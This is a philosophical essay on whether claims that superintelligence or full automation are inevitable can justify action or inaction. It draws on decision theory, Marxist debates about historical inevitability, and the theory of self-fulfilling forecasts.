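A policymaker makes the student's mistake by reasoning that superintelligence will either come or not, and regulation is a nuisance either way, so there should be none. This would be a good argument if regulation affected neither the chance of superintelligence nor what it would be like. But the inevitability claim is supposed to establish that, so the table can't be used to support the claim.

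### When the outcome drops out

Sometimes the independence condition does hold, and then the idle argument is partly right. Suppose that none of the acts open to you changes the probability of the outcome O. The expected value of an act *a* can then be written as

EV(*a*) = P(O) × V(O) + W(*a*),

where V(O) is the value of O itself and W(*a*) is the expected value of everything that does vary with the act. The first term is the same for every act, so it makes no difference to which act is best. This is true whether P(O) is 1 or 0.5. An unalterable fifty-fifty chance drops out of the comparison just as completely as an unalterable certainty, so what matters is that you can't influence the outcome, and confidence that it will happen is neither here nor there.

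Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives a case in which acting can be pointless even for someone who causes the outcome. You and Mary each have a button. If either of you presses, a government department will improve the world the next morning, and later presses do nothing. You can press only before eight o'clock, and you are certain that Mary will press just after eight. If you press, you cause the improvement, but it would have come the next morning anyway. So if you care only about the improvement and not about who causes it, pressing is no better than not pressing.

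A company that builds the first superintelligence would likewise have caused it, but its founders might still be right that their decision made no difference to whether anybody built one. That depends on whether their rivals are as reliable as Mary, which is a factual question. Even if they are, Kment's example leaves out most of what people argue about in AI, because Mary's press would produce exactly the same improvement on the same morning. If she were going to press a year later, your press would bring the improvement forward by a year. If her button sometimes wrecked the world instead, it would matter a great deal whose button was pressed first.

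All of this belongs in W(*a*), along with the cost of acting. Suppose a government is certain that AI will replace most office workers. The harm is 1,000 units if this happens in five years, but 600 if it happens in fifteen, because people have time to retrain. A policy that delays the change by those ten years prevents 400 units of harm, so the government should adopt it if it costs 50.

So someone whose only aim is to prevent O, and who really can't change its probability, is wasting their effort. This applies to fewer activities than people usually suppose.

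### Evidence and causes

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes the two main theories of rational choice by how they interpret the requirement that states be independent of acts. *Evidential decision theory* requires probabilistic independence, which means that learning you will perform the act shouldn't change your credence in the state. *Causal decision theory* requires causal independence, which means that the act shouldn't influence the state. Usually a state is independent of an act in both senses or in neither. For the student, studying both raises the chance of passing and is evidence that she will pass.

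They differ in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and a transparent box that holds £1,000. Last night an excellent predictor guessed what you would do. If she guessed that you would take only the closed box, she put £1,000,000 in it. Otherwise she left it empty. Suppose you are 95 per cent confident that she guessed correctly.

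On the evidential theory, you should take just the closed box, because its expected value is 0.95 × £1,000,000 = £950,000, compared with 0.05 × £1,001,000 + 0.95 × £1,000 = £51,000 for taking both. On the causal theory, you should take both, because the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and you get the extra £1,000 either way. Philosophers have disagreed about this for more than fifty years.

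The causal theorist's reasoning in Newcomb's problem resembles the fatalist's. Both theorist and fatalist argue that the matter is settled and that one act is better however it is settled. But your choice of boxes doesn't affect what the predictor did yesterday, whereas going to the shelter affects whether a bomb kills you. So a causal theorist can accept the argument about the boxes and reject the one about the air raid.

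A similar split can arise over AI. Suppose a founder thinks her AI company is too small to affect whether superintelligence arrives. She also thinks that strong commercial pressure, if it exists, will probably lead both her and the big companies to build. Her decision to build would then be evidence that the pressure is strong. Suppose her credence in superintelligence is 0.9 if she builds and 0.5 if she doesn't, she regards superintelligence as a loss of 100, and building would earn her 10. If she treats her choice as evidence, building is worth −90 + 10 = −80 and abstaining is worth −50, so she should abstain. On the causal theory, her choice doesn't change the chance of superintelligence, so building is better by 10.

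The causal answer seems right for this founder, at least if she has no moral objection to taking part. Abstaining would suggest that the industry is under less pressure, but it would not reduce that pressure. The two theories may not disagree about her case, though. Vassend (2022), who favours the causal theory, explains in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* that careful evidentialists take account of whatever causes both the act and the outcome. The founder presumably knows how much pressure she is under. Once she includes that in her evidence, her choice gives her no further evidence about what the big companies will do, and both theories lead to the same decision. Harder cases arise when people who think alike face the same choice, since their decisions may be correlated.

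### Certain because one is going to act

Unlike the small founder, the head of a leading laboratory makes a decision that may have a large effect. Suppose he is 99 per cent sure that his laboratory will go ahead. He thinks superintelligence is 99.9 per cent likely if it does and 10 per cent likely if it stops. The overall probability he gives to superintelligence is then 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.10, or about 0.99. He can honestly say that superintelligence is all but certain, even though stopping would cut the chance of it by almost 90 percentage points.

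Like the forecast that the bakery will almost certainly open, this one depends on what somebody intends to do, but this time he is forecasting his own decision. If he then gives the inevitability of superintelligence as his reason for building it, he is reasoning in a circle. Dummett holds that people know about the future in two ways, by prediction from causal laws and by what he calls "knowledge in intention". I can know that I will be at home this evening because I intend to be. But I can't treat that knowledge as an obstacle to going out, because I lose it as soon as I decide to go out.

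If the head of the laboratory were completely certain that he would go ahead, the evidential theory could not assign a value to stopping. That value depends on the probability of superintelligence given that he stops, which is the probability that he stops and superintelligence comes anyway, divided by the probability that he stops. Both probabilities would be zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. The causal theory avoids this problem because he can still ask what would happen if he stopped. An evidentialist might answer that someone who is still making up his mind should not be certain what he will decide.

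Isaac Levi took that answer further than most. His weak thesis is that a person making a choice must regard every option as a serious possibility, and his strong thesis is that the person should assign no probabilities to the options at all. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) supports the strong thesis with an argument about betting. Suppose you are choosing between tea and coffee, you prefer tea, and someone offers you a bet that pays £10 if you choose tea. You can guarantee a win by choosing tea, which you wanted anyway, so you should be willing to pay up to £10 for the bet. If the price you would pay measures your credence, you are certain that you will choose tea. But then coffee is no longer a serious possibility, and you have nothing left to decide. Levi concludes that the credences people use to calculate expected values shouldn't cover their own options.

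Wlodek Rabinowicz objected that someone with any doubt about choosing tea would be foolish to pay £10 for a bet that can return at most £10. Levi replied that the doubt is out of place, because the bet and the drink are chosen together. Alan Hájek rejects Levi's thesis altogether in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He argues that people usually have better evidence about their own choices than onlookers do, so it would be strange if only onlookers could have credences about those choices.

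Hájek also objects that the gaps in credence would spread. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, quote his example of a man choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, whose wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence about where he will go, he can't have one about whether his wife will worry. By the same reasoning, the head of a laboratory deciding whether to build superintelligence couldn't have a credence about whether it will exist, if that depended entirely on his decision. Hájek finds such gaps absurd, but Liu and Price think they are harmless. They compare the chooser to a detective who was 75 per cent sure that the butler did it, but has just found new evidence and is still thinking it over. If asked for her credence now, she should say that she is working on it. Liu and Price suspect that much of the dispute is about what to call a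 credence.

Nobody has to settle this dispute before acting. To compare building with stopping, the head of the laboratory needs the probability of superintelligence given each option. How likely he is to choose each option doesn't affect the comparison, so even if Hájek is right and the head can be 99 per cent sure that he will build, his confidence gives him no reason to build.

### If the past determines everything

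Some people think the future is settled because they believe in determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including people's choices. But determinism doesn't imply that superintelligence, if it comes, was coming whatever anyone did. If the past settled that engineers would build superintelligence, it settled the outcome through the engineers' work, just as Chrysippus's patient recovers through the doctor's treatment.

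However, determinism creates a problem for dominance reasoning. Kment discusses a bet that the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised. You can raise your arm or keep it down, and you are certain that determinism is true. The bet is about whether yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature together guaranteed that you would keep your arm down.

| Act | Yesterday guaranteed "arm down" | Yesterday did not |
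|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | +$10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | +$1 | −$10 |

Nothing you do now affects yesterday, and raising your arm leaves you $9 better off in both columns. Yet you are bound to lose a dollar if you raise it, because the state of the world yesterday can't have guaranteed that you would keep it down, and you are bound to win a dollar if you keep it down. Ahmed and Kment both think you should keep it down, although on the usual versions of causal decision theory you should raise it.

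Kment proposes holding fixed the facts that your decision doesn't affect and asking how well each option would turn out given those facts. He shows that this amounts to a mixture of evidential and causal decision theory. You should compare your options evidentially if you assume that facts beyond your influence determine your act, and causally if you assume that they don't. If you aren't sure, you should average the two results, weighted by your credence in each assumption.

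Not everyone will accept this, because it departs from causal decision theory in some versions of Newcomb's problem. But whichever theory is right, a determinist still has options to compare, and some are better than others. Someone who thinks the past already determines whether there will be an AI treaty can still expect a treaty to be more likely if people like them work for one.

### Acting when the outcome is almost certainly fixed

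Hardly anyone is completely certain that an AI outcome is beyond their influence. Let *q* be your credence that O is fixed, in the sense that nothing you can do will change whether it happens. Suppose that if O isn't fixed, a certain act would lower its probability by δ. Let V be the value of avoiding O and *c* the cost of the act. The act is then worth

(1 − *q*) × δ × V − *c*.

Suppose δ is 0.02, V is 10,000 and *c* is 5. If you were sure that O wasn't fixed, the act would bring an expected benefit of 200 for a cost of 5. As *q* rises, the act becomes less attractive:

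| Credence that O is fixed | Value of acting |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95 |
| 0.90 | 15 |
| 0.975 | 0 |
| 0.99 | −3 |

The act is worthwhile as long as *q* is below 0.975. The break-even point is 1 − *c*/(δ*V*), so it moves closer to 1 as the stakes (*V*) rise or the burden of acting (*c*) falls. With *V* at 1,000,000, it would be 0.99975. A person can therefore be nearly sure that an outcome is fixed and still have good reason to work against it.

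In the formula, *q* is the credence that O is fixed, which can be much lower than the credence that O will happen. Say you are 60 per cent sure that superintelligence is fixed, and think it is 97.5 per cent likely if it isn't fixed, because you doubt that governments will do much. Your credence that it will happen is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.975 = 0.99. Using 0.99 for *q* would give a loss of 3 units from acting, whereas the correct value, 0.6, gives a gain of 75.

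The formula also leaves out anything the act achieves when O is fixed. If the same work would help people prepare, and that preparation would be worth 6 units when O is fixed, the act is worth doing at every value of *q*. Safety research, for example, might help prevent a disaster and might also make superintelligence a bit less dangerous if nobody could stop it from being built.

### Working against a near-certain catastrophe

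The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone. On 1 April 2022 he published a post announcing that the institute's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarises the post in three claims: humanity is very likely doomed, because making AI systems pursue what people want is extremely hard and nobody has a workable plan; the right thing to do is maximise the logarithm of the odds of survival; and the way to do that is to aim at dying with dignity.

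Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* remarks that the date left readers unsure how much of this was a joke. But the definition of dignity it quotes makes mathematical sense. The odds of survival are the probability of survival divided by the probability of extinction. Each doubling of these odds adds one bit of dignity, even if a project only moves the chance of survival from "approximately 0% to still approximately 0%". Raising the chance from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent adds one bit, as does raising it from 50 to 67 per cent.

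This is quite clever psychology. People find it hard to work at something they expect to fail, and Yudkowsky gave them a goal they could make progress on. Ladish thinks Yudkowsky chose the wrong goal. Even granting that doom is very likely and that the log odds are what matter, Ladish finds the talk of dying demotivating and would rather "play to your outs". In card games, an out is a card that could still win you the game. A player who needs one particular card should play as though it will come up, because if it doesn't, they will lose however they play.

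Log odds can mislead people choosing between projects if they count bits separately in each scenario and then average them. Maximising the log odds of overall survival is the same as maximising its probability, because the two always rise together, but averaging bits across scenarios can give a different answer. Imagine someone who is 90 per cent sure that humanity's chance of survival is 0.1 per cent, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is 50 per cent. One project would add a bit only if the grim view is correct, and another would add a bit only if the hopeful view is. The grim project looks nine times better when bits are averaged, but it raises the overall chance of survival by about 0.09 percentage points, while the hopeful project raises it by about 1.7. Even a committed pessimist should therefore put a lot of effort into projects that would help if the grim view is wrong.

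But Yudkowsky warned that people who plan for the hopeful case may start assuming one particular stroke of luck after another, until their plans fit a world that almost certainly isn't the real one. The calculation above avoids this only because it gives the hopeful view its proper weight of 10 per cent.

Many people will distrust this kind of reasoning, because large enough stakes can justify almost anything. The worry goes back to Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven made it rational to believe in God. If V is the value of the whole future of humanity, the break-even point for *q* is so close to 1 that the formula seems to require any sacrifice for any scheme with even a tiny chance of working.

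One response is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. But any cut-off looks arbitrary, and if preventing a catastrophe took tiny contributions from a million people, each could dismiss their own as too unlikely to matter, and the catastrophe would happen. Acting on a small chance is also often ordinary. In the earlier example, if *q* is 0.97, there is a 6 in 10,000 chance that the act makes the difference. A seat belt is far less likely than that to save your life on any one journey, and nobody thinks wearing one is fanatical. Pascal's reasoning becomes alarming when it leads people to take drastic steps, such as giving up their careers or breaking ordinary moral rules, for a tiny chance of success.

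The better response, I think, is to doubt the value of δ.

When a chance is very small, people can seldom tell whether an act would make things slightly better or slightly worse. A protest against an AI company might win over the public or make the cause look unreasonable. Suppose you are 51 per cent confident that an act would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.02, and 49 per cent confident that it would raise it by the same amount. The expected value of δ is then 0.0004. With V at 10,000, the act brings an expected benefit of 4 units for a cost of 5, so it isn't worth doing even if you are certain the outcome is still open. Yudkowsky's post argues against desperate, rule-breaking schemes, and a good reason to agree with him is that the people most tempted by them are often wrong about whether δ is positive or negative.

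## Testing whether the claim undercuts itself

Fighting a catastrophe that seems nearly certain can be sensible, but working hard for an outcome that seems certain looks odder, because the outcome ought to arrive without the work. Critics say that people who do such work contradict themselves. A separate complaint is that forecasts about human behaviour can change that behaviour, so publishing the claim that superintelligence is inevitable might make superintelligence more or less likely. These complaints are easy to confuse, but whether people are consistent doesn't determine whether their forecasts are correct.

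### Nobody founds an eclipse party

The charge of inconsistency became well known as an objection to Marxism. In the *Communist Manifesto*, Marx and Engels declared the victory of the working class inevitable, but they also spent years organising workers to achieve it. In the 1890s the German law professor Rudolf Stammler asked why they bothered. The Bolshevik leader Nikolai Bukharin presents Stammler's objection as a dilemma in *Historical Materialism*: either socialism is as certain as an eclipse and no more needs a party than an eclipse does, or it does need a party and might not come.

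Drago makes the same objection to Mechanize, whose essay on the inevitability of full automation ends with an advertisement for software engineers who want to help "accelerate the inevitable". He thinks people who really believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to do anything for it. He compares Mechanize to Marx, who wrote a pamphlet to start a revolution he considered a law of history, and to Calvin, who believed in predestination but "behaved like he was wrong" by continuing to preach.

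The advertisement is consistent. Barnett and colleagues treat the date as open, so they are recruiting people to change it. Stammler's dilemma would apply to them only if they thought the date was fixed too. They come close to saying it is fixed when they claim that technologies will arrive in "roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses. But "roughly" leaves some room, which they need because an engineer who couldn't bring automation forward by even a week would have no reason to join them.

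The comparisons with Marx and Calvin don't show an inconsistency either. A Calvinist can say that God decided to save certain people by having someone preach to them, or simply that God commands preaching. Marx thought workers would make the revolution, so encouraging them was part of the process he predicted. Drago makes a better point when he adds that the worldwide revolution never came, despite Marx's efforts, because that is evidence that Marx's forecast was false.

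Drago also suggests that Mechanize has a motive for calling the outcome inevitable. AI companies are short of talented people, and recruits are easier to find if they believe the claim. He cites Meta's reported offer of a billion dollars to a single researcher, who turned it down and got an offer of half a billion more. If a few people are worth that much, it is harder to believe that their decisions make no difference.

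### Plekhanov's arithmetic

Plekhanov gave the most careful early reply to Stammler in *On the Role of the Individual in History* (1898). He called the eclipse example absurd because nothing people do helps cause an eclipse. He agreed that nobody would join a party to bring about an eclipse that was certain to happen without them. But they would only be avoiding useless work, and their refusal wouldn't be evidence about how people act when they can help cause an outcome.

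He then explained the mistake as one of arithmetic:

1. An event A will happen once a certain sum of circumstances, S, is in place.
2. A forecaster shows me that part of S already exists and that the rest will exist by time T.
3. I want A to happen, so I am delighted, and I go to sleep until T.
4. But the forecaster's S included my own work, which amounts to *a*. While I sleep, the sum is only S − *a*.
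5. If somebody else takes my place and contributes *b*, and *b* equals *a*, the sum is S again and A happens on time.
6. If nobody does, A happens later, or less completely, or not at all.

Suppose a project needs 1,000 years of engineering work and has 100 engineers, so it should take ten years. If one engineer stops working and nobody replaces her, the other 99 finish about five weeks late. If half of them stop, the project takes twenty years, and if they all do, it never finishes. Each engineer could have correctly predicted at the start that the project would succeed, but none of them could infer that it would still succeed if they all stopped working because of that prediction.

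Plekhanov noticed that the forecaster had also miscounted, by assuming that the listener would keep working. The forecaster should subtract the work people stop doing because they heard the forecast, and add the extra work it encourages others to do. If S is still complete after these corrections, A will happen at T, partly because people heard that it would.

This answers Stammler, but it also limits what a believer in inevitability can say. Someone who tells an engineer that her work will bring full automation closer is telling her that *a* is greater than zero. In that case her refusal would subtract *a* and delay automation by the same amount. If another engineer would do her job equally well, her refusal makes no difference, but neither does her joining. So a recruiter can't consistently tell applicants that they will speed things up and tell people with moral doubts that staying away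 is futile. (How replaceable such people are is a question of fact.)

Plekhanov also thought that believing in necessity usually makes people more energetic. His examples were the Puritans, who rejected free will and were the most vigorous party in seventeenth-century England, and Luther, who said "Here I stand, I can do no other." He also mentioned the scientist Joseph Priestley, who had answered a similar charge by asking where anyone could find more active people than believers in necessity. Plekhanov concluded that people who do nothing after hearing that their cause is bound to win were probably lazy already.

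That seems too quick. MacIntyre's *Prediction and Politics* (1963) describes committed socialists who became passive because of the same belief. Before 1914 the German Social Democrats expected capitalism to collapse eventually, and they used this to justify carrying on with their routine from day to day. In Russia the Mensheviks thought that socialists had to wait for capitalism to develop, while Lenin and Trotsky refused to wait. Plekhanov himself ended up siding with the Mensheviks. The Germans and the Mensheviks held back because their theory implied that the time to act hadn't come, not because they were idle by temperament.

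The belief can produce either energy or patience, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which. It shows only that a person can believe an outcome is certain and work for it without contradiction, provided the certainty takes the work into account. Shaw (1988), in *Plekhanov on the role of the individual in history*, finds Plekhanov's treatment of free will and determinism unsatisfactory but thinks the issue is largely irrelevant to Marxism. Subtracting *a* from S works the same way whether or not the sleeper was free to stay awake.

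### What rational people are bound to do

G. A. Cohen, a Canadian philosopher who tried to restate Marx's theory of history with the precision of analytic philosophy, said that if the socialist revolution is inevitable, it is so because of what people, "being rational, are bound to do", and not in spite of what they may do (quoted in Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen*). A packed restaurant on Valentine's Day is nearly inevitable in this sense, because people will choose to go there, whereas an eclipse will happen whatever people do.

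Left Voice still calls Cohen's view fatalist. Bukharin took fatalism to be the belief in a blind destiny that the human will cannot affect. By that definition Cohen is not a fatalist, because he attributes the outcome entirely to what people choose to do. A better criticism is that he may be wrong about what rational people would do.

Suppose 10,000 workers would each gain 1,000 units from a revolution and lose 20 by taking part. Each participant adds one ten-thousandth to the chance of success, so if everyone takes part, the revolution is certain to succeed and each worker ends up 980 units better off. But a worker who thinks only of her own interests expects joining to gain her 0.1 units and lose her 20, so she stays at home and hopes the others will fight. The others reason the same way, so there is no revolution.

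This is the free-rider problem. Bertram and Carling (2016), in *Zabrnięcie w rewolucję*, argue that right-wing critics have long used it to ridicule the Marxist theory of revolution, and that it is especially awkward for Marxists who use rational choice theory themselves, as Cohen's colleagues do. Wolff (2011), in *Gerald Allan Cohen*, recounts that Andrew Levine and Erik Wright criticised Cohen for neglecting problems of collective action, and that Cohen and Will Kymlicka wrote a detailed rebuttal. Even so, Cohen lost the certainty he had while writing his book that Marx was right about history, and didn't know how anyone could tell.

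The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytical Marxism* reports that Jon Elster, another member of Cohen's circle, accused Marx of substituting "wishful thinking" for social analysis in his account of how a communist revolution would come about. Elster wanted to know how individuals' choices would add up to the predicted result. The same question is worth asking about any claim that an outcome is inevitable because of what people will do. If a forecaster calls those actions "rational" but can't describe what each group will want and why it will act, the argument has a gap.

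Elster also studied what happens when everybody acts on a belief that couldn't be true of everybody. If each worker thinks "the others will make the revolution, so I don't have to", they can't all be right. The same goes for AI researchers who each think the others will handle safety.

The free-rider problem is much less serious for people who think advanced AI is inevitable. Mechanize can pay engineers, so it doesn't need them to sacrifice themselves for humanity, and investors and companies expect to keep a large part of the profits. It is therefore fairly easy to explain why self-interested people would build the technology, and in this respect the Mechanize forecast is better than Marx's.

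People who want to stop or slow AI do face a collective action problem. A company that holds back gives up its own profits for a safety benefit that everyone shares, so each company would prefer that its rivals hold back instead. This is a real reason to expect development to continue, but an outcome that follows from rational choices is inevitable only while the incentives stay the same. A government could change them by fining companies that go ahead or paying those that wait, and rational companies would then behave differently.

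If sensible people will build full automation because they think it desirable, good evidence that it would be terrible should make some of them stop. The others could keep going because they fear rivals, but that is a different explanation of why automation would happen, and it needs its own defence.

### The midwife

Cohen came to think that the Marxist attitude to inevitability did harm even if it was consistent. In *Hegel in Marx*, one of his Gifford Lectures, he called it the "obstetric" conception of politics. On this view, capitalism is pregnant with socialism and the politician is a midwife. Marx thought politics could shorten and lessen the birth pangs, so the midwife has plenty to do. Her work can be difficult, but it doesn't include deciding what kind of baby she delivers.

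Cohen traced this idea to Hegel, who held that a problem in philosophy yields its own solution once someone has developed it fully. Marx applied this to society, arguing that a social order would perish only when a better one had matured inside it, so humanity would take up only problems it could solve. Cohen thought this was plainly false. He saw no reason in twentieth-century history to believe that a society in trouble always contains the solution.

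Cohen also thought it was dangerous to trust that the answer will appear, because people who do so stop working out what they want. Marxists had neglected the design of a socialist economy, arguing that nobody should write recipes for the kitchens of the future. Cohen replied that without recipes "there's no reason to think we'll get food we like."

Barnett's own work includes a problem that needs a recipe. Drago quotes his guess, from earlier in 2025, that wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. If machines do the work, most people will have to live on something other than wages. Mechanize answers that the gains will spread widely, because rich countries already redistribute a lot of income and the wealthy haven't managed to stop them.

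That may be right, but the steam engine led to the existing welfare states only because people argued about them, drafted laws and voted. Drago also doubts that governments would keep supporting people whose work they no longer need, and points to oil states whose rulers do well while the population suffers. Someone who thinks automation is coming regardless therefore has more reason to work on how people will be supported than on speeding it up, unless that support is already well designed.

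### Which claims survive the charge of inconsistency

The objection about the eclipse party works only against someone who says that an outcome will come at a fixed time and in a fixed form whatever anyone does, and who then asks for help in bringing it about. It is hard to find anyone who holds exactly that view about AI. People who think the outcome is certain but its date isn't can try to hasten or delay it without contradicting themselves, and those who think its form is open can try to improve it. Those who think it is certain because people like them will keep working can keep working, but they shouldn't say that nobody could stop it.

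Bukharin's claim that socialism is inevitable becomes much weaker when he explains it. He says socialism will inevitably come *if* society is to continue to develop, and he admits that Marxists know the direction of history but not its speed. So the claim is conditional and gives no date. It is compatible with founding a party, but also with socialism never arriving, because society might stop developing.

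People can also slip from predicting what will happen to claiming what people should do. *The inevitability fetish*, by jodi7768, separates three claims that tend to run together in talk about AI: that you can't stop it, that you shouldn't stop it, and that you should build and spread it as fast as possible. A person can consistently accept the first and reject the other two. Mechanize's case for the third rests on the benefits of automation, so it would be just as strong if automation weren't inevitable.

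The case for working on full automation might be stronger if automation were not inevitable. If it would be wonderful but might never happen, working on it could determine whether we get it at all, whereas if it is coming anyway, the same work only brings it sooner. So Mechanize's belief in inevitability makes joining the company less important, although it may make applicants feel better about joining.

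### Planets and pigs

A consistent believer can still mislead people, because a claim about the future of society becomes part of that society once someone publishes it. MacIntyre illustrates this by contrasting the planets, which astronomers' predictions don't affect, with pig farming in Britain between the wars. Many small farmers went in and out of pig-breeding in a regular cycle. When pigs were scarce, pig prices were high and feed was cheap, so many farmers started breeding at about the same time. This produced a glut, pig prices fell, feed became expensive, and the farmers gave up together, which made pigs scarce again.

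An economist who knew the number of farmers and the size of the market could have predicted the next glut, but only if the farmers didn't know about the cycle. A farmer who reads that a glut is coming next year doesn't buy more pigs, and if enough farmers read it, the glut doesn't happen. MacIntyre adds that knowing about a pattern isn't always enough to escape it, since people may have no alternative or may prefer what they already have.

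Karl Popper used the term *Oedipus effect* for the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts, whether the prediction helps to bring about the event or to prevent it. In the Greek story, Oedipus's father hears a prophecy that his son will kill him, so he abandons the baby. Because of this, Oedipus doesn't recognise his father when they later meet, and kills him.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote on simultaneous discovery, named the helpful kind the *self-fulfilling prophecy* in 1948. He meant an initially false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his best-known example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the rush causes the bank to fail, which seems to prove the rumour right.

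Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the belief to be false at first. If a bank really is insolvent, a rumour of its failure may speed up the collapse, but the rumour was true before anyone acted on it. People who accuse AI companies of self-fulfilling prophecy therefore have to show that superintelligence wouldn't have come without the talk about it, not just that the talk helps companies raise money.

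### The response function

To see how belief affects events, let p be the probability the public gives to an outcome, and let the *response function* f(p) be the outcome's actual probability when the public believes p. If people believe whatever a trusted forecaster announces, an announcement of p is accurate only if f(p) = p.

Take the response function

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

Suppose superintelligence would have a 20 per cent chance of arriving if nobody believed it was coming. Belief makes it more likely, perhaps because investors fund it and students choose to work on it. If a forecaster announces a probability p, the actual probability becomes 0.2 + 0.6p. Announcing 0.95 therefore raises the actual probability from 0.2 to 0.77, but the forecast is still too high. A forecast is accurate only if p = 0.2 + 0.6p, which gives 0.4p = 0.2 and so p = 0.5.

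Belief can also work the other way, as in

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p.

In this example, the outcome has a probability of 0.9 if nobody expects it. Expecting it makes people take precautions, which lower the actual probability by half the announced figure. Announcing 0.95 therefore lowers it to 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.425. An announced probability p is accurate if p = 0.9 − 0.5p, so 1.5p = 0.9 and p = 0.6.

In both examples a forecaster has a motive to exaggerate. Under the first function, someone who wants superintelligence can raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.77 by announcing 0.95 instead of the accurate figure. Under the second, someone who dreads it can lower its probability from 0.6 to 0.425 by announcing 0.95. So a promoter and an alarmist could publish the same inflated number, hoping for opposite effects. This may partly explain why AI enthusiasts and pessimists so often sound alike.

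Events won't reliably expose the exaggeration either. Under the first function, the outcome happens 77 per cent of the time after the forecaster announces a probability of 95 per cent, and whenever it happens, the forecaster seems to have been right. One success can't show whether 95 or 77 per cent was the more accurate forecast, or what would have happened if the forecaster had said nothing.

### Can any published forecast be accurate?

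Two papers from 1954 showed that a published forecast of human behaviour can be accurate even though people react to it, contrary to what some people concluded from examples like the pig cycle. Herbert Simon considered election polls, where some voters join the side that is ahead in a poll and others rally to the side that is behind. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani considered economic forecasts, such as the forecast of a price. Both papers showed that if people's reaction to a forecast is continuous, at least one forecast will still be correct after everybody has reacted.

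For a single probability the proof is short. "Continuous" means that a small change in what people believe never causes a jump in the actual probability. Consider the gap f(p) − p. At p = 0 the gap can't be negative, because f(0) is a probability and so at least 0. At p = 1 it can't be positive, because f(1) is at most 1. A continuous quantity that goes from zero or above to zero or below must equal zero somewhere, and at that point f(p) = p. This value of p is called a *fixed point*. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani used L. E. J. Brouwer's more general theorem, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

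Plekhanov had described something similar when he imagined a forecaster who accounted for everything, including the discouragement and encouragement the forecast would cause.

An accurate public forecast may be impossible if the response to it isn't continuous. Suppose a law bans the largest AI projects as soon as the official forecast of a disaster reaches 50 per cent. The probability of disaster is 90 per cent without the ban and 20 per cent with it. Any forecast below 50 per cent is then too low, because the ban doesn't take effect, and any forecast of 50 per cent or more is too high, because it does. If hundreds of governments and companies each reacted at a slightly different level, the overall response would be closer to a smooth curve and the problem would nearly disappear.

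The theorem also doesn't specify where the fixed point is. A forecaster could try to find it by trial and error. Under f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, announcing 0.95 makes the actual probability 0.77, announcing 0.77 makes it 0.662, and further repetitions approach 0.5. But this method can fail if f(p) = 1 − p, which roughly describes the pig farmers if p is the probability of a glut. Announcing 0.95 then makes the probability 0.05, announcing 0.05 makes it 0.95, and the forecaster alternates between the two forever, even though announcing 0.5 would have been accurate from the start. Someone forecasting the arrival of superintelligence can't repeat the experiment, because it can arrive for the first time only once.

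### Inevitable, or only if people think so

There may also be several fixed points, and this matters more than anything else for claims of inevitability. Take f(p) = p²(3 − 2p), which gives these values:

| What the public believes (p) | Actual probability f(p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1 |

Whether people forecast that the outcome is inevitable or impossible, the forecast will come true if everyone is certain of it. Merton's bank is roughly like this. It is safe while depositors trust it, but it fails once they all expect it to.

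A claim of inevitability can be accurate once everyone accepts it even if the outcome was avoidable, because this requires only f(1) = 1. Unconditional inevitability requires f(p) = 1 for every value of p, so the outcome would come even if nobody expected it, nobody invested in it and no student wanted to work on it. It also requires that people couldn't stop the outcome in any other way, since they can change more than their beliefs.

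These two situations look identical from inside a society where everyone already believes. To tell them apart, one needs to know what would happen if belief were lower. When an AI executive says that superintelligence is inevitable and points to the enormous sums investors are spending on it, he is describing how people behave when p is high. Investors are spending much of that money because they expect the technology to work and don't want to miss it. Their spending is fair evidence that f(p) is high when p is high, but not evidence about f(0.1).

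Amodei's charge that belief in inevitable doom is self-fulfilling needs the same scrutiny. For the charge to hold, the belief would have to make doom more likely, because people who despair stop taking precautions. But it could easily make doom less likely, because frightened people take more precautions. His charge could be true of people who have given up but not of the public as a whole.

### Whether belief helps or hinders

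Plekhanov thought that strong people who learn that something they hate is inevitable may slacken, which then helps to bring it about. Others, he thought, fight harder, with what he called "the vigour of despair". f slopes upwards if most opponents slacken and downwards if most fight harder.

Marxism itself may be an example of the downward slope. Marx and Engels predicted that capitalism would go through worsening crises until workers overthrew it. MacIntyre mocks the assumption that capitalists couldn't learn anything from reading *Capital*. By his account, employers saw that squeezing workers as hard as possible would cause trouble later, so they made room for trade unions. Governments learned to manage the economy through spending and financial controls, and capitalists escaped the slump as the farmers had escaped the pig cycle.

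The crisis of 2008 showed that MacIntyre overstated his case when he wrote in 1963 that there were no longer any slumps. It is also hard to separate the influence of Marx's prediction from the influence of the strikes and depressions that people could see for themselves. But MacIntyre's main point survives, because the people who had the most to lose if the prediction came true had the money and power to do something about it.

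With AI, the effect presumably depends on who believes the claim. If engineers believe that full automation is coming, some will join the companies building it, as Mechanize hopes. Legislators who believe it may give up on regulation or hurry to pass it. Rival companies and governments that believe it may race one another. A single number p for "the public" covers all these people, so f may well rise over part of its range and fall over another.

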